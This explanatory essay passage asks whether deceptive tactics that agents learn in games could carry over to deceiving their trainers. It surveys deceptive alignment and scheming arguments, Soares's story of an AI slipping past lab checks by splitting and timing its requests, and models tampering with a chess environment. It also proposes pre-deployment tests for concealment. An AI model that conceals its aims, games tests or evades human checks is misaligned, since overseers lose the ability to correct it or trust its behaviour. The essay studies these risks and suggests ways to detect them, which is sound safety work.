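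On this view, a poker agent can bluff without aiming to deceive anyone, or even to win. A developer would then predict more by asking which actions training strengthened, and in which situations, than by asking what a reward-seeker would do.

In 2023, Turner added a note that the essay addresses policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment. AlphaZero is a harder case, because its search compares moves by their expected results and usually picks the best. But the search maximises the network's learned estimate of those results, which can be badly wrong, as KataGo's was with rings of stones.

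### From opponents to trainers

Could practice in misleading opponents lead an agent to mislead the people who train it? The argument that it could has four premises:

1. Training rewards the agent for success against an observer who reacts to what it does.
2. Concealing things from that observer helps the agent succeed.
3. The agent learns to model what the observer knows and expects.
4. The agent treats its trainers as another observer of the same kind.

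If all four are true, the agent has both the ability to conceal things from its trainers and a reason to do so.

The best-known arguments for expecting agents to conceal things from their trainers do not start from games, but they give the strongest reason to think that concealment could extend from opponents to trainers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes "deceptive alignment", in which a system understands the objective its developers are training it on and pursues that objective only as a means to some other goal. Its good behaviour depends on how the trainers would react, much as a player's bets depend on how the opponent would.

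In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith calls an AI a "schemer" if it performs well in training in order to gain power later. Such an AI would have to understand that it is in training and what the training rewards, care about what happens after the training episode, and expect good performance to bring it power later. Carlsmith's main reason for concern is a counting argument. An AI that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, whereas an AI with almost any long-term goal might do well in training as a way to gain power. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed AI that understands its situation and was trained by the standard methods of the time.

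A schemer would have a reason to treat its trainers as opponents even if it had never played a game. Practice at bluffing would mainly make it better at concealment.

Nate Soares argues that training an AI against deception might not remove this risk. Deceiving its operators may in fact help the AI reach its aims, and a good problem-solver tends to discover useful facts. In his deliberately fanciful story, an AI sends long lists of instructions to a laboratory, where human checks delay them. Its developers have trained it to drop any thought of avoiding the checks, so it translates the delays into an abstract problem and solves that with search strategies it has practised on strategy games, among other things. The solution is to send a dozen smaller requests first and wait for a particular weekday. None of the steps looks deceptive by itself, and the developers could not train them all away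 without making the AI worse at solving problems.

### Objections to each premise

In self-play, the opponent is the observer who reacts, and misleading the trainers would not raise a reward that depends only on the rules of the game. The first premise fits trainers better when the reward comes from people's ratings, because people can give high ratings to answers that only look good. Carlsmith expects careless human feedback to teach AIs to appear better behaved than they are, but this could happen without any training on games.

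Concealment also has to do an agent more good than harm, and Carlsmith gives several reasons why scheming might not. Training could change a schemer's goals even if it performed well, and it might never gain the power it sought. It would also have to keep working out when to behave and when to act on its real aims, which could lower its performance. Developers might be able to increase this disadvantage by putting the AI under time pressure or making it write out its reasoning in a form that people can read.

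An agent also does not need a model of the observer to bluff successfully, since a CFR program for Kuhn poker can learn to bluff with only a table of regrets. Bluffing therefore does not show that an agent tracks what others know.

For a board-game agent, the weakest step in the argument is from misleading opponents to misleading trainers. AlphaZero's input describes the board and contains nothing to indicate that trainers exist, so AlphaZero could not treat them as observers however well it played. A language model can read about how developers train and test such models, which makes the step possible. It would still have to learn something like "mislead anyone whose reactions matter" instead of "mislead this opponent in this game", and training would reward both equally. In the closest available experiment, He and colleagues' AI-LieDar tests, training on hidden-role games changed the kind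 of deception much more than the amount.

Counting the goals that fit an agent's training does not show which one it will learn. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject Carlsmith's counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, and Turner also criticises such arguments in a memo on the website TurnTrout. A count helps predict the goal only if training is about equally likely to produce each one that fits, and CoinRun is a reason to doubt that. When coins were placed randomly in 2% of levels, always running right still earned nearly full reward, and many other goals would also have fitted. Yet the agents became much better at going for the coin.

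Carlsmith accepts that training pressures could outweigh the number of possible goals. But he acknowledges in *Scheming AIs* that a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers rests on some version of the counting argument, so the case is much weaker if Belrose and Pope are right. Soares's argument would be unaffected, because it depends on deception being useful to the AI, not on how many goals would make it useful.

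*More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (Schneier, 2025) reports that, in tests by Palisade Research, some language models facing a much stronger chess engine tried to win by tampering with the game environment. This is not evidence of transfer from self-play unless there is evidence that the models' training included self-play.

### Tests before deployment

Even if developers cannot predict an agent's tactics, they can look for them before releasing it. They can freeze the agent and train an adversary against it, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. This is a better test than more games against copies, which share the agent's blind spots. The developers could add other kinds of opponents, such as programs trained to imitate humans and programs with a different design. They should track which tactics the agent uses, not only how often it wins, because an agent that starts setting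 traps may win no more often than before.

If the adversary finds no weakness, the developers have learned only that this training method, with this amount of computing power, was not enough to find one. They should report both the method and the computing power, because a much shorter search might have missed even KataGo's weakness to rings.

Developers can test whether a bluff depends on what the opponent knows by changing which cards the opponent can see and keeping everything else the same. Suppose a poker agent trains with an input that marks any card its opponent can see. If it bets with the jack just as often when the card is visible, the bet doesn't depend on what the opponent knows. Without that input, the test would be uninformative because the agent couldn't tell the two situations apart.

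The same design can test for concealment from trainers. Developers would give the agent identical tasks with and without signs that someone will check its work, then compare its behaviour. Suppose the agent never misbehaves in 300 tasks that appear to be unchecked. If it misbehaved in 1% of such tasks on average, the developers would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, so the true rate is probably lower. But this calculation assumes that the agent acts as it would outside the test. A scheming agent that recognised the test would behave well, and the 300 clean results would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

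Changing the rules can stop a tactic from serving its purpose, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. In hide-and-seek, for example, developers could permanently wall in the seekers in full view of the hiders. If the hiders still rushed to lock the ramps, they would be following a habit that no longer helped them hide. The agent must be able to observe the change, because otherwise it may fail only because it doesn't know about it. Developers should also record skill and goal separately, since hiders that efficiently lock useless ramps have kept their skill but are no longer using it to hide, whereas hiders that bump into walls have lost their skill.

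Another training run with the same settings may produce different tactics, so developers should repeat the training. If a tactic appears in a quarter of runs, three runs have a 42% chance of all missing it, and eight runs have a 10% chance. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained 176 agents on Yokai, a cooperative game, using 22 implementations of Other-Play and eight random starts for each. The scores of separately trained agents fell into clusters, and the researchers warn that too few runs could miss some clusters. In one implementation, three of the eight agents were noticeably weaker than the rest.

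Wolski and colleagues also tested whether agents play worse together when their code differs than when only their random starts differ. They discarded the 11 implementations whose agents played badly even with their own copies. Among the other 11, separately trained agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85. Developers may therefore reasonably rerun one program with new random starts instead of writing it several times, though the study covered only one game and one method. Different tactics can produce similar scores, so a developer would still have to count bluffs or traps in every run.

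A single run in that study took up to nine hours on one graphics processor. Training an agent like KataGo eight times would take far more computing time, so a developer might repeat a shorter version instead. But a short run can end before a tactic appears. For example, a short run of AlphaGo Zero would have ended before it learned ladders.
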